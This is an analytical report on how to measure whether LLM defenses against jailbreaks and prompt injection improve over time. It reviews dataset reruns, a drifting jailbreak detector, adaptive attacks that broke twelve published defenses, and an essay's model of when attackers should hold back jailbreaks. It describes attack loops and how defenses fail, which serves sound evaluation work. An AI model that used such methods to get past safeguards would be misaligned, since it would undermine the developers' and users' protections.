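The developer behaves as before, but the only sign of the cycle is the 12 in the top row. Testers should therefore look for cycles mainly along the rows, where a newer model may have lost resistance that an older one had. They would also need to keep old attacks separate, because counting the better of A and B each time would give 30 percent against every model.

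Attackers may still become less effective in some circumstances. An attacker with only a few tries might use them all on new methods. Attackers that are trained models can also forget strategies that used to work. *DARWIN* (2026) warns that continual retraining may cause this problem, called catastrophic forgetting. Saving a copy of the attacker from each date would preserve its earlier abilities for testing.

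### Attacks that spread

Phages in a laboratory culture adapt to the bacteria in that culture, but a jailbreak made with one company's model can also work on another's. The Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* describes attacks that researchers made with LLaDA 8B, a small model that can fill in missing text. These attacks succeeded against GPT-5 on 53 percent of the harmful goals, compared with 13 percent for the next best automated method.

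An attacker from 2026 may have practiced on another company's model, or on a free one at home, so the date of an attack is weak evidence of which defender shaped it. A matrix can still show that 2026 attackers are stronger than 2024 attackers, but not that they improved in response to the defender in the test. Biologists can check for such a response by letting one side evolve while holding the other fixed. Researchers can use the same control with attackers trained in a laboratory, but hardly with the people who jailbreak commercial chatbots.

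Attackers may also have an advantage because jailbreaks spread faster than knowledge about defenses. Biologists predict that the side that disperses more will be ahead, and Penczykowski and colleagues cite comparisons in which parasites that spread more readily than their hosts also tended to be better adapted to them. A jailbreak posted online is available to anyone. But Barton-Cooper writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies that accept reports of jailbreaks almost always require non-disclosure agreements that stop researchers from telling governments or other developers. One company's discovery may therefore not help the rest. These agreements also leave gaps in any public archive of old attacks.

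When biologists can't store their organisms, Gandon and colleagues suggest comparing populations from different places instead of different times. This works best when populations evolve in cycles, and only if they are at different points in the cycle. The equivalent for language models would be to test attacks made for one company's models on another's. Attackers share methods, so companies probably face similar attacks at similar times, which makes this a poor substitute for keeping old models.

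### Defenses that developers plan

Bacteria acquire resistance through random mutations, but developers can study the logs of attacks on their hosted models, train against whatever worked, and prepare for attacks that nobody has used yet. Davies attributes the gains in safety to engineering investment. He found that capability benchmark scores accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in jailbreak resistance (R² = 0.097).

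A later release date therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger defense. Davies says the latest models from some providers took his team about 30 minutes to jailbreak and those from others about five hours. If the models in a matrix's columns came from different companies, a fall in attack success along a row might show only that the last company spent more on safeguards. Following one company's models over time would avoid this, although its spending might also vary from year to year.

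Developers can also update filters between model releases, so the defender's date for a hosted system should be the day of the test, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

### Who still has the old models?

Outsiders can't preserve a hosted model, and the provider may change it without warning. Michaelov and colleagues cite a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which accuracy at identifying prime numbers differed by up to 60 percent between the March and June 2023 versions. Those versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the study. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that lets users choose an exact version, commits to keeping it available and gives assurances that it will do both.

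An outsider starting in December 2026 would have little history to work with. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists November 30, 2026 as the retirement date of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Apart from one special case, the oldest model still running on Anthropic's own platforms is Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some services. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026 and the last standard text versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027, though some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity afterwards.

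Anthropic has removed the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, from the newest version of its programming interface. If an old experiment used a custom temperature, a tester can't repeat it exactly on a new model.

Researchers can try stored prompts from 2024 on any future model, but once GPT-5 is retired, outsiders will have no ordinary way to try attacks from 2027 on it. Such tests of new attacks on old models would provide the best evidence of whether attackers have improved.

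Anthropic has made the most explicit commitment to preservation. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond any he had seen at other AI labs. Anthropic still retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to their number, and it acknowledges that researchers lose access for comparative studies.

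Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, is a special case. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paid users can still chat with it and that others can request API access. The company intends to approve requests liberally but hasn't promised the same access to other models.

The commitment to keep weights does not mention filters or system prompts. A revived model without its original filters would be a different defender, and one running behind today's filters might look much stronger than it originally was. To restore the host as it was, a company would need to archive the entire system.

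OpenAI's retirement policy includes no comparable promise about weights, though some users have asked for one. In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported on a GPT-4o supporter who wanted OpenAI to adopt an archive policy and release the model's weights (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). Earlier, *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history* (2024) called for ways of retiring models that respect developers' interests and still allow research across versions.

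Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, avoid most of these problems. A researcher can keep an exact copy and run it without filters or with saved filters. Copies can still vanish from public sites, so Michaelov and colleagues advise storing one if the license allows it. *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial* (Alvy, 2026) describes a volunteer network that shares copies of open-weight models, especially those most at risk of disappearing. However, open-weight models are a poor guide to the best defenses, as Davies reports that they were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

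Developers are best placed to run a full time-shift test because they may have the old weights, filters and attack logs, but they also have an interest in a flattering result. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute could run the test more independently, but it would need developers to restore access to retired models. Independent researchers can run the whole experiment today on open-weight models. For hosted models, they would have to test each one repeatedly until the developer retires it, and save the results.

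### Attackers from the future

Testers have to wait for "future" attackers to exist, and biologists face the same limit with parasites. The "future" parasites in the pond-mud study came from a later time than the hosts they were tested on, but that time had already passed when the researchers dug up the mud.

In December 2026, a tester can find attackers that appeared after the release of a 2024 model, but none for a model released last week. The newest column of the matrix therefore contains only past and contemporary attackers. Adaptive attacks can reveal weaknesses that present methods can find, but they can't substitute for methods that nobody has invented. The only way to learn how a 2026 model holds up against the attackers of 2028 is to keep it until then and test it.

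### Attacks held back

Even contemporary attackers may be stronger than they appear, because some may be saving their best jailbreaks. A 2026 essay, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, gives a simple model of the choice between using a jailbreak now and saving it. The developer can discover and block a jailbreak more easily once it has been used. A saved jailbreak may stop working anyway, but a later model may be more capable and so more useful to a criminal.

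Let Δ be the number of months the attacker waits. The jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so the chance that it still works is 2^(−Δ/h). The capabilities of models double every τ months, and the essay assumes that each doubling adds one unit to the value of misuse. A working jailbreak is worth 1 unit now, 2 units after one doubling and 3 after two. The expected value of waiting is the value multiplied by the chance of success:

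U = (1 + Δ/τ) × 2^(−Δ/h)

To find the best delay, take the logarithm of U, differentiate it and set the result to zero. This gives 1/(τ + Δ) = (ln 2)/h. The delay can't be negative, so:

Δ* = max(0, h/ln 2 − τ)

The essay sets τ to 4.3 months. This matches an estimate by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, that the length of task models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every 131 days. The essay gives no figure for h, so the half-lives below are only illustrations.

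| Half-life of jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works | Expected value compared with immediate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 1 day | 99% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

With a half-life of 12 months, the attacker should wait about 13 months, even though the jailbreak will probably have stopped working by then. Most of the uncertainty comes from the half-life. Doubling it to 24 months lengthens the best delay by about 17 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, but a shorter doubling time could lengthen the best delay by at most 4.3 months.

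The model comes from an essay's argument about incentives, which provides no evidence that attackers are actually waiting. It assumes that attackers plan strategically and that developers strengthen their safeguards after discovering attacks. The author thinks well-funded groups are reasonably likely to be stockpiling jailbreaks, but admits that some new language models are still vulnerable to very common ones, which weakens the assumption about developers.

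The result also depends heavily on the assumption that value grows by one unit per doubling. If value doubled along with capability, U would become 2^(Δ/τ − Δ/h), and the attacker would always gain by waiting longer if the half-life was longer than the doubling time. If the value of misuse leveled off instead, the attacker would wait less. The essay acknowledges that growth could be faster or slower than this.

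Withholding attacks would distort a time-shift matrix because testers usually date an attack by when it became known. Suppose that in the first made-up matrix every attacker kept each new method secret for a year. A tester in 2026 would collect the methods of 2025 and record a success rate of 12 percent against the 2026 model, although attackers could achieve 30 percent. If the delay stayed constant, the yearly trend would survive because every row would be late by the same amount. If attackers began releasing their methods sooner, several years of discoveries could arrive together and look like a sudden gain in skill. Testers who develop their own attacks depend less on what others reveal, but they may still be less skilled than the groups withholding their methods.

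## What do red-teaming datasets show when they are run again on newer models?

Reruns of old attacks show no steady improvement. Some newer models resist them better than their predecessors, others resist them worse, and a few improved and then got worse again. Each rerun fills in one row of the attacker-by-defender matrix, so it measures only changes in the defenders.

A fall in the attack success rate is harder to interpret than a rise. The developer may have trained the newer model on the old prompts, which would make it look more secure than it is. Such training can't easily explain a rise, so a rise is a real regression on those prompts if the testers scored both models the same way.

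### The same 726 prompts, one generation later

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) ran the same prompts on two generations of models from four companies. Twenty-six professional red teamers wrote 726 prompts that sought help with illegal acts, disinformation or unethical behavior. Half the prompts were text only, and the other half made equivalent requests using images. Human annotators rated how harmful each reply was on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely", producing 82,256 ratings.

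All figures in the table are percentages, with the older model first. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts of ratings.

| Models | Attack success rate | Ratings of moderately harmful or worse | Default refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19 → 27 | 15 → 13 | 63 → 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9 → 19 | 6 → 8 | 13 → 1 |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62 → 55 | 53 → 43 | 2 → 1 |
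| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39 → 34 | 31 → 27 | 31 → 40 |

Attacks became more successful against the GPT and Claude models and less successful against Pixtral and Qwen, though the Pixtral models remained the easiest to attack. (Pixtral Large is a bigger model than Pixtral 12B as well as a newer one, so its improvement may not be due to better safety training.)

The paper's prose and its appendix table give different first-phase success rates for GPT-4o. The prose gives 6.7 percent for image prompts and 4.3 percent for text prompts, while the appendix gives 9 and 30 percent. The appendix is more credible because it agrees with the counts of individual ratings and with the changes between generations that the paper reports. GPT's rate on text prompts fell slightly, from 30 to 26 percent, by the appendix figures, but rose sixfold by the prose figures.

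The success rates also depend on a low threshold for harm. For seven of the eight models, the rate matches the share of ratings above "not at all harmful", so a reply that an annotator found only mildly harmful counts toward the attackers' success. (For Claude Sonnet 3.5, the ratings give 11 percent instead of 9.) With a higher threshold, the result for GPT reverses. Ratings of moderately harmful or worse fell from 15.2 to 12.7 percent, and ratings of very or extremely harmful fell from 9.4 to 5.5 percent. The Claude models did worse both at the low threshold and at "moderately harmful or worse", where ratings rose from 5.7 to 8.2 percent.

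### Fewer refusals and a new panel

Much of the increase in mild harm probably comes from a change in how the models decline requests. Annotators marked GPT-4o's reply as a default refusal (a generic reply such as "I can't help with that") in 63 percent of their ratings, compared with 0.4 percent for GPT-5. A bare refusal contains nothing an annotator could call harmful, but a longer reply might, even if it leaves out most of what the user wanted.

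Annotators also found the longer replies harder to judge. They agreed exactly on 79 percent of comparisons for GPT-4o and 62 percent for GPT-5. Across all the models, they disagreed most often over whether a reply was harmless or mildly harmful, which is where GPT's increase occurred.

The increase for GPT came entirely from the image prompts, where the success rate rose from 9 to 27 percent. Ford and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o had an 83 percent chance of giving a default refusal to an image prompt and a 40 percent chance for a text prompt. GPT-5's chance was about 0.1 percent or less for both. GPT-4o may therefore have seemed strong on images because it usually refused them by default. It might also have refused many harmless image requests, but the dataset can't be used to test this because it contains only adversarial prompts.

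In Ford and colleagues' counts, GPT-4o and both Qwen models gave default refusals more often than either Claude model. These counts don't support their claim that frequent refusals explain the Claude models' low attack success rates. Most of Claude Sonnet 3.5's ratings were for replies that engaged with the prompt harmlessly.

A more serious problem is that the annotators changed between phases. Seventeen people rated the first generation and 12 rated the second. The analysis of refusals includes 29 participants, so the two panels apparently did not overlap. Any difference between generations could therefore reflect a difference between the panels.

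Ford and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences in how strict annotators are, but it can't fully separate the effect of a stricter panel from the effect of more harmful models. This uncertainty is reflected in the standard error for the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, which is 0.24, about four times as large as for differences among the first-generation models, which one panel rated.

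A stricter second panel could not explain the whole pattern, because the rates for Pixtral and Qwen fell. But it would most affect models whose replies were often close to the line between harmless and mildly harmful, as GPT-5's were. If the second panel had also rated a sample of the older replies, the researchers could have measured the difference in strictness directly. The evidence for a regression is stronger for Claude than for GPT, but in both cases it depends on how well the statistical model corrects for the change of panel.

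### Three attack programs on successive versions

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Robustness Over Time* by using the same judge, GPT-4, for every model. They tested successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen with three attack programs from 2023. GPTFuzz makes random changes to jailbreak templates that people wrote. PAIR uses one language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly and another to judge the results. TAP is a more elaborate version of PAIR that explores several lines of rewriting and drops the unpromising ones.

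The paper is unclear about whether the researchers replayed the same prompts on each version or ran the attack programs again for each one. Its introduction describes generating adversarial inputs with stand-in models and then testing them on different versions, which sounds like a replay. But its section on jailbreaks explains that the attacking model refines its prompts using the target's outputs, which suggests a new run for each version. The second reading is more likely, since PAIR and TAP are designed to work that way. If it is right, the results show how well each version resisted the same attack procedure from 2023.

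The paper reports refusal rates. The table subtracts them from 100 to give the percentage of harmful questions that each version did not refuse.

| Version | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Plain question, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 86 | 75 | 71 | 29 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 44 | 64 | 61 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 75 | 77 | 71 | 3 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 79 | 50 | 38 | 46 |
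| GPT-4, November 2023 | 66 | 45 | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 46 | 32 | 21 | 15 |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 86 | 37 | 28 | 31 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 78 | 89 | 79 | 46 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 54 | 78 | 73 | 32 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 45 | 78 | 65 | 28 |

GPTFuzz's success rate against successive versions of GPT-4 fell from 79 to 66 to 46 percent, then rose to 86 percent in April 2024. A tester who stopped in January would have reported steady progress. GPT-3.5 also became more resistant in November 2023, then lost most of that gain two months later. These reversals are much too large to be noise between runs, because the standard deviation over three runs never exceeded about four points for the GPT models.

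The top row of the second made-up matrix had the same pattern, because the developer reintroduced an old weakness while fixing a new one. Liu and colleagues' results show that GPT-4's gains against GPTFuzz didn't last, but we can't tell from them whether something similar happened at OpenAI.

The conclusion also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4o became more resistant to all three programs between May and November 2024, so comparing only its versions shows improvement. But it started out much less resistant than GPT-4, and its later gains did not close the gap for PAIR, which succeeded 78 percent of the time against the last GPT-4o version, compared with 50 percent against GPT-4 in June 2023.

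Testers need a baseline because some of TAP's "successes" may be questions that GPT-4 would have answered anyway. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 failed to refuse 46 percent of the harmful questions when the researchers simply asked them (the column for plain questions), but only 38 percent when TAP rewrote them. The attack apparently made some questions look more suspicious.

Running a dataset of plain harmful questions on successive Qwen models would show a large improvement in safety, but it would not reveal that the PAIR attack still worked. Across four generations of the smallest model, from Qwen 1.5 to Qwen 3, the share of plain harmful questions that the model failed to refuse fell from 75 to 9 percent, while PAIR's success rate fell only from 84 to 82 percent. Across three generations of the 72-billion-parameter model, the share for plain questions fell from 78 to 8 percent, while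 PAIR's success rate rose from 65 to 85 percent.

The results for Llama are mixed. Between the small chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, PAIR's success fell from 57 to 41 percent and TAP's from 44 to 32 percent, but GPTFuzz's rose from 24 to 32 percent. Results for the paper's base models, which have no chat or safety training, are harder to interpret. The original 7-billion-parameter Llama reportedly refused 97 percent of the plain harmful questions, but it more likely failed to produce a usable answer, which the judge could count as resistance.

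### Scores that change without an attacker

Models can change a lot between releases, even on tests without jailbreaks. The prime-number result mentioned earlier, from the 2023 study of ChatGPT by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, is an early example.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison of open-weight models in *The Moving Target*. They tested 12 models, three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on five benchmarks with 200 questions each. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next. In a simulation where the models' underlying accuracy stayed the same, chance produced an average change of only 2.2 points. Of the real changes, 47.5 percent were declines.

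Only two of the five benchmarks concern safety, and neither tests jailbreaks. In one, based on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements, the model judges whether a statement is toxic. In the other, based on XSTest, a dataset designed to detect over-refusal, the model judges whether a request should be refused. Fan and colleagues call both synthetic proxies because simple rules derive the correct answers from the datasets' labels. The Yi models improved on both benchmarks with each generation, while the Qwen models got worse on both each time. Seven of the 16 changes in safety scores were declines.

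The audit can't show whether any of these models became harder to jailbreak, but it suggests that a change of several points between two releases is ordinary and may not continue. Ford and colleagues tested only two models from each company, which is too few to establish a trend even if every difference they found is real.

### Training on published prompts

A model may resist an old attack because its developer trained it on that prompt. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) states that providers incorporate known jailbreaks into their safety training, but doesn't test this. Liu and colleagues suppose that OpenAI optimized GPT-4o against jailbreaks because the subject had attracted so much attention by 2024. They consider it unlikely that their test data overlapped with the models' training data, but acknowledge that OpenAI and Meta have not released the training data.

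The success rate can also fall without any such overlap. After Liu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen 2 on about 20,000 general safety examples, it refused more often under all three attack programs but did worse on several ordinary classification tasks. When attacks on a newer model fail, the developer may have trained it on the exact prompts, on other examples of the same technique, or on safety more generally. Only the last two are likely to help much against prompts that weren't in its training data.

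Keeping some prompts secret can help separate these explanations. Suppose 400 prompts from 2024 succeed 30 percent of the time against a model from that year. The testers publish a random half and keep the rest private. Two years later, the published prompts succeed 5 percent of the time against a new model and the private ones succeed 25 percent of the time. The success rate has fallen by 25 points on the published prompts but only five points on the private ones, so most of the apparent progress would be specific to the published set. If both halves had fallen to 5 percent, the testers could be more confident that the new model was better at resisting attacks of that kind.

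The provider of a hosted model receives every prompt testers run on it, so private prompts don't stay entirely private. Ford and colleagues sent all 726 prompts to the four companies in the first phase, and those companies could in principle have trained on them before the second phase, even if nobody published them. Testers could avoid this by saving some prompts for the newer model, but then they could compare the two models on those prompts only if they could still run the older one.

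Training on the old prompts should lower attack success rates, so it could have contributed to the improvements for Pixtral and Qwen. It is a poor explanation for the higher success rates against GPT and Claude. If OpenAI and Anthropic did train on some of the prompts, new prompts of the same kind might have shown an even larger regression.

Even if a newer model really does worse on old prompts, it could still be harder to jailbreak overall. An attacker needs only one method that works, and the dataset might not include the best method against the older model. If that method fails on the newer model, the score won't reflect the improvement.

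### A frozen detector meets newer attacks

Piet and colleagues instead kept the defense the same while the attacks changed. Their defense was a detector, a small language model trained to recognize jailbreaks before they reach a chatbot. The dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained the detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent.

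These results form one column of an attacker-by-defender matrix, in which the same detector faces attacks with time shifts from zero to plus nine months, so the rise in misses must come from the attacks. Nobody in 2023 could have encountered the detector, so the rise doesn't show that attackers were adapting to it. They were presumably trying to get past the chatbots of the time, and their newer prompts happened to look less like the ones in the training data.

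A prompt can evade a detector and still fail to get a harmful answer, so the increase also doesn't show that the later prompts were better jailbreaks. Mistral 7B, the test model, gave no harmful response to 43 percent of the jailbreaks that a continually updated version of the detector missed.

The stream of attacks was also partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts came from 76 jailbreaks on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which ones worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten at random and combined them with harmful requests. Half the draws favored jailbreaks with the most votes, to represent novices, and half favored those gaining votes fastest, to represent experienced users. The dataset therefore relies on votes to estimate which jailbreaks people were using. With so few distinct jailbreaks, a handful of popular new ones could account for much of the rise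 in misses.

The decline could also look smaller than it should because the detector was built on Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024. That model's original training data may have included some of the later jailbreaks, in which case the detector was not limited to data from early 2023.

This column can't be combined with the row from Ford and colleagues to estimate progress in both attack and defense, because the two studies have no attackers or defenders in common. Estimating both would require testing several generations of attacks on several generations of models, as a study of Google's Gemma models has done.

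### What weekly retraining changed

Piet and colleagues also tested a detector that they retrained every week. The current detector labeled that week's new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and the researchers added the labeled prompts to the training data without checking the labels. They then trained a new detector on all the data collected so far and used it the following week.

Retraining almost eliminated the decline. With both detectors set to raise false alarms on 0.1 percent of harmless requests, the frozen detector missed 4.2 percent of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one missed 0.3 percent. In the final month, the frozen detector missed 5.5 percent and the retrained one missed 0.3 percent. Retraining with correct human labels did no better, apparently because the attacks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognize most new ones and learn from them.

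In the matrix, the retrained detectors lie close to the diagonal because each one is tested on attacks no more than a week newer than its training data. Their low miss rate shows that the defense kept up with the attacks in this dataset. The difference between their miss rate and the frozen detector's shows how much the updates contributed.

Self-labeling worked only when the detector started with enough human-labeled data. When it started with one week of that data instead of a month, and false alarms were allowed on 1 percent of harmless requests, the retrained detector missed 2.5 percent of jailbreaks, slightly more than the 2.0 percent a frozen detector missed. A detector retrained with human labels every week missed 0.2 percent.

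The retrained detector also did badly against attacks missing from the dataset. Piet and colleagues tested it on prompts from GCG and another automated attack program, AutoDAN. It caught only 14 percent of the GCG prompts and 10 percent of the AutoDAN prompts that drew harmful answers from the test model. GCG dates from 2023, the same year as the detector's training data. The detector had kept up with the jailbreaks people shared on websites, but this did little to help it detect a different kind of attack.

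A second system did better on these prompts by combining each suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and counting how many kinds of harmful answer came back. It caught 79 percent of the successful GCG prompts and 51 percent of the successful AutoDAN prompts, and its performance stayed constant throughout the ten months. However, it missed 4.1 percent of the successful ordinary jailbreaks in the dataset, while the retrained detector missed only 0.2 percent of all jailbreaks at the same false alarm rate.

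## What does testing with adaptive attackers show that re-run datasets miss?

Adaptive testing shows whether a defense holds up against an attacker who can study it and try again. The prompts in a re-run dataset are fixed, so a model may resist thousands of them and still be jailbroken by someone who works on it for an afternoon. In October 2025, researchers tested 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks and broke all of them, most with a success rate above 90 percent. But an attacker with unlimited tries will break old and new defenses alike, so testers have to measure progress by how much effort each break took instead of by success rates.

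### The strongest attacker who knows the defense

Security researchers call a defense robust only if the strongest attackers can't reliably get past it, even when they know how it works. In their test of 12 defenses, Nasr and colleagues cite Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military codes for this standard. Attackers can often find out how a defense works, so one that relies on secrecy may not last.

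Machine learning researchers learned the same lesson from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers published many defenses against such images, and others kept breaking them with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner and a 2020 paper by Tramèr and others among their examples. The title of the 2018 paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, points to one cause. Many attacks follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output. A defense that merely hides the gradient stops those attacks, but an attacker who notices can work around it.

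Image researchers had programs that used little compute and broke defenses better than people could, but language model researchers have no equivalent. GCG, the automated attack mentioned earlier, makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to find a suffix of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words). Skilled people routinely do better, so no single program can stand in for the strongest attacker.

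### Twelve defenses, four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues describe their attacks as versions of one loop. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores how close each came to working, selects the most promising and bases the next round on them. The researchers ran this loop in four ways: with gradients, with a model trained by reinforcement learning, with a search program in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and with people. More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

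Only two of the 12 defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested against jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98 percent of the time against RPO and 100 percent against Circuit Breakers. The other ten were tested against prompt injections, so most of the paper's evidence is about that related problem.

Seven of those ten were add-on defenses that the researchers paired with several models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks while reading text that may contain planted instructions. One of the seven, Spotlighting, uses markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against four models using Spotlighting.

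| Model using Spotlighting | Fixed attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 99 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 99 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 1 | 99 |

The paper's main text reports that attacks on Spotlighting and a similar defense, Prompt Sandwiching, had success rates "as low as 1%" in static tests and above 95 percent when the attacks were adaptive. Adaptive attacks did succeed far more often, but the 1 percent comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama already trained to resist standard injections. On GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive search fell short of 95 percent, succeeding 47 percent of the time against Spotlighting and 69 percent against Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

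Results on GPT-5 Mini also show how little a fixed attack can reveal. The fixed attack never succeeded against the model, whether it had no defense or any of the seven tested, so rerunning that attack would have given all eight systems the same perfect score. The adaptive search succeeded between 47 and 81 percent of the time, depending on the defense.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defense worked. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since the planted text must then have caused them. Against MELON on Llama, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time without a description of MELON and 95 percent of the time with a full one.

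A defense can add some resistance while making the agent less useful. The filter PIGuard reduced the search's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100 to 71 percent, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74 to 39 percent.

These results don't show that attackers had become much better by 2025. Nasr and colleagues say that existing ideas were enough, and they noticed no completely new strategy among the prompts that the search found. The gap between 1 and 99 percent comes mainly from letting the attacker adapt. If a time-shift experiment compared stored prompts from 2024 with adaptive attackers from 2026, the effect of letting attackers try again would therefore look like two years of progress. To avoid this, every row of the matrix needs the same kind of attacker.

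### What the success rates can't compare

Nasr and colleagues decline to rank the defenses. They followed each defense's original evaluation where they could, so the benchmarks differ, and they chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work against each one. They also say they did not set out to study how hard any defense is to break. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and argue that nobody should call a defense secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. This approach makes sense for deciding whether a defense works, but it leaves out most of what someone tracking gradual progress would want to know.

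The contest results show how much depends on who is attacking. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69 percent of them. But only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the program. If a yearly contest attracted more entrants each time, defenses could appear to weaken just because more people were trying.

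In the contest, six models were attacked both with and without PromptGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions. For five of them, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter on. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9 to 24 percent. The filter is unlikely to make a model easier to hijack, so the rise probably happened because different people entered or contestants tried harder, though they didn't know which models had defenses. Similar differences between attackers could mislead a tester comparing two generations of models.

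### When every defense falls

A simple model shows why success rates stop being informative. Suppose each query has the same chance, p, of breaking a defense, and the attacker may make n queries. The chance of at least one success is:

ASR = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Now suppose p is 5 percent for an old model and 1 percent for its successor.

| Queries allowed | ASR, old model | ASR, new model |
|---|---|---|
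| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |
| 800 | 100% | 100% |

Each query is one-fifth as likely to break the new model as the old one, but attackers with 800 queries succeed about equally often against both. The median number of queries before the first success still differs, at 14 for the old model and 69 for the new one. Real adaptive attackers learn from their failures, so their chances improve over time, but their overall success rate approaches its ceiling in the same way.

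Nasr and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B and a hardened version of it, MetaSecAlign 70B. With no other defense in place, the fixed attack succeeded 35 percent of the time against Llama and 5 percent against MetaSecAlign, which looks like a large improvement. The adaptive search, with up to 800 queries, succeeded 100 percent of the time against Llama and 96 percent against MetaSecAlign, which looks like almost no improvement. The median number of queries needed rose from 14 for Llama to 37 for MetaSecAlign, so the hardening made attacks slower but would barely hinder an attacker who can send 37 queries.

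Even the median can mislead, because the researchers calculated it only from successful searches. Adding Prompt Sandwiching to GPT-5 Mini reduced the search's success rate from 75 to 69 percent, yet the median fell from 58 queries to 38, as if the defense had sped up the attack. If the defense turned some slow successes into failures, those searches would have dropped out of the calculation. Testers can avoid this by counting each failed search as "more than 800 queries".

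Weak attackers cause the opposite problem, because every model scores zero. Timm and colleagues, of the nonprofit FAR.AI, ran the same 1,500 combinations of known techniques on successive models. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or its successor, Claude Fable 5, or for GPT-5.5 or its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't show whether either successor is much stronger than the model it replaced or no stronger at all. If one in 2,000 combinations worked on the older model, a test of 1,000 random combinations would still find none that worked about 61 percent of the time.

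Developers face the same problem and change their tests. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its jailbreak benchmark with a harder one whose attackers probe, adapt and escalate over a conversation, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The new benchmark probably measures current models better, but scores from before and after the change aren't comparable unless OpenAI also runs the new test on the old models. Even then, the results may not show how earlier models performed at launch, because OpenAI's comparison figures come from the latest versions of those models, which may differ from the versions it launched.

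### How long does it take an expert?

The best-known figures on attacker effort come from the UK AI Security Institute, which reported that jailbreaking two leading systems released six months apart took 10 minutes and seven hours. The institute doesn't name the systems or say they are successive models from one developer, so the difference may partly reflect which companies built them. Davies, whose team does this testing, calls time-to-jailbreak "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

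Each figure is also a single result, and how long a search takes depends partly on luck. Suppose testers have the same chance of success in every minute they work. The probability that one of two equally strong defenses lasts at least r times as long as the other is then 2/(1 + r). For a fortyfold difference this is about 5 percent, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation for the institute's result. For a twofold difference it is 67 percent, so a rise from three hours to six between two single tests would be very weak evidence of improvement.

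The two times also cover different work, because the seven hours include inventing an attack and the 10 minutes exclude the time other people had spent discovering the public weakness. Once a new attack becomes public, the next person may need only minutes to use it, unless the developer has fixed the weakness.

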